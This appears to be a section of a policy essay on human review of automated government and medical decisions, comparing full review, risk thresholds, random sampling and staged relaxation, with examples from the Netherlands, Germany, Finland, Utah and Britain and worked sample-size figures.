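Thresholds can also concentrate delay on particular groups. The Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, and parents could lose their payments during an investigation. Human review was part of the harm because the people selected for it were treated as suspects. An office can reduce this risk by continuing to pay during the review and by comparing how often each group is selected with how often officials find errors in that group's applications.

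### Random samples

German tax offices have been able to issue income tax assessments without an official since 2017, unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. The law sets four minimum conditions for the software that selects cases. It must send a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases to officials, and officials must examine the ones it flags as risky. Officials must also be able to pick out cases themselves, and the authority must regularly check that the selection works. Taxpayers can also bring their case to an official by writing an explanation in a free-text box on the return.

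The law doesn't specify how many random cases are sufficient. It also forbids publishing details of the selection that could help people evade tax, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the sample is large enough.

EU customs law, which applies in Finland, similarly allows random checks alongside the risk-based ones that make up most controls. But an officer who opens a random container is mainly checking the importer. To check the software behind an automated customs decision, the officer has to work out the duty independently and compare the results. Finland's 2023 reform also made agencies responsible for monitoring the quality of their automated decisions, and a random sample is a practical way to do that.

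If a fault affects 1% of cases, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. Each case has a 0.99 chance of being unaffected, so the chance that all n cases are unaffected is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 299 cases. If reviewers recognise only half of the affected cases they read, they need about twice as many cases for the same chance of finding one.

| Share of cases affected | Sample if reviewers recognise every affected case | Sample if they recognise half |
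|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of cases, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. An office with 10,000 claims a week and one with a million both need to sample about 300, so sampling adds much less review work per claim at the large office.

The speed of sampling matters more. A fault that affects 1% of claims will affect 100 a week in a system that handles 10,000. If officials check 300 claims every week, they will probably see a case in the first week. At ten minutes each, those checks take 50 hours a week. If officials spread the same 300 checks over a year, the fault could affect 5,200 people before officials have a 95% chance of having seen a case.

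Officials can check a case affected by a new fault without noticing the fault. Suppose the software already gets 5% of claims wrong for various reasons. A sample of 300 will contain about 15 errors, and a new fault affecting 1% of claims will add about three. The total often varies by that much by chance, so a manager who only counts errors will probably miss the fault. Detecting the rise from 5% to 6% by counting alone would take about 5,600 checks for a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Officials need far fewer checks if they record the cause of each error, because three claims with the same wrong rent ceiling stand out among 15 unrelated errors.

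Samples can also miss a fault that makes every decision wrong for a small group. If the group makes up 0.1% of claims, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one of its members. An office that knows which groups are at risk, such as tenants in mobile homes, can take a separate sample from each. One or two claims from the group would then be enough to reveal the fault, because the decisions on all of them are wrong.

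Almost nobody waits when officials review only a small sample of claims. The office can check decisions after they take effect, which delays no one, or hold the sampled claims until an official has reviewed them. But sampling gives individuals very little protection. Of 500 wrong decisions a week, about 485 would never reach an official.

### Full review that relaxes with evidence

A regulator can also require human review of every decision at first, then relax the requirement as the software builds up a record, much as California does with safety drivers. Everyone waits for a person at the start, but those reviewed cases provide the evidence for deciding who still has to wait later.

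In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. The patient answers questions about their health and pays $4. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's review, but it still refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

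Delaying a prescription renewal can be dangerous, because a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets. A renewal is also easier to decide than a first prescription, since a doctor has already chosen the drug. But a renewal can be wrong if the patient has developed kidney disease or started another medicine, and the software may learn this only if the patient mentions it.

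Doctronic's best-known result predates the pilot. The company told Utah that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This agreement doesn't show that the plans were right, and urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions. The pilot's reviews can provide better evidence if the doctors record what they changed and why, and if someone follows the patients afterwards.

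As with the cleared chest X-rays, if doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Utah would need about 3,000 renewals without a serious mistake to show that the rate was below one in 1,000. The state could gather that evidence without making most patients wait if it kept reviewing a sample after the software began to work alone.

Counting by drug class also makes some patients wait much longer for the rule to relax. A class with 100 renewals a week would reach 250 in under three weeks, while one with five a week would take almost a year. Pooling similar drugs would shorten the wait but could hide a problem with one of them.

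If doctors approve the first 250 renewals without reading them, the record will look perfect and the state will relax review because of it. The first patients may also be unusually healthy or comfortable with technology, so the software could do worse with later patients. A new version of the software creates the same problem as a new drug, because the old record describes a system the company no longer uses. The rule therefore needs a way to restore full review and enough doctors to do it.

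Britain may move towards staged authorisation of medical AI. In recommendations published on 10 September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) called for regulation that "evolves alongside the technology itself", and staged authorisation would fit that aim. A hospital could first have people read every chest X-ray alongside the software. It could then let the software report the clearest normal films while people read a sample, and extend the software's role only if they kept finding no errors. Letting the software report films on its own would require a change to the radiation regulations.

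### The designs side by side

The housing office example illustrates how the designs compare. The office gets 500 of its 10,000 weekly decisions wrong, and 410 of those errors are among the 1,000 high-risk claims. Suppose also that 1,500 decisions are adverse, including 250 that are wrong. As before, officials correct half of the errors they see and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. The last column covers a new fault that causes 100 more wrong awards each week, all of which the software rates as low-risk.

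| Design | Claims that wait for an official | Errors corrected, of 500 | Correct decisions spoiled | Cases of the new fault that an official sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 250 | 95 | 100 |
| Adverse decisions only | 1,500 | 125 | about 12 | 0 |
| Above a risk threshold | 1,000 | 205 | about 6 | 0 |
| Random sample | 300 | 7 or 8 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Full review, later a random sample | 10,000, later 300 | 250, later 7 or 8 | 95, later about 3 | 100, later about 3 |

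The threshold gives the largest net reduction in individual errors, 199 compared with 155 under full review, because officials wrongly change few correct decisions when they don't review the easy claims. This depends on the software identifying which claims are risky. If its risk estimates were no better than chance, reviewing 1,000 claims would on average correct only 25 errors and introduce nine or ten new ones.

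Reviewing adverse decisions corrects fewer errors than the threshold does, but those errors may be more serious, since each one deprives a tenant of money. This rule also doesn't depend on the software's estimate of its own reliability, because anyone can tell a refusal from an award.

Under full review, officials see the most cases of the new fault, but each of the 50 officials sees only about two and could again take them for isolated slips. A single specialist who reads a sample containing three cases could more easily recognise a pattern.

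The office can combine these designs. Reviewing every adverse decision, every high-risk claim and a random 300 would take at most 2,800 reviews a week, and fewer where the groups overlap. Each official can review 190 claims a week, so 15 of the 50 could do it. At least 7,200 tenants would get their decision at once, and the other 35 officials could telephone landlords, hear objections and correct faults found in the random sample.
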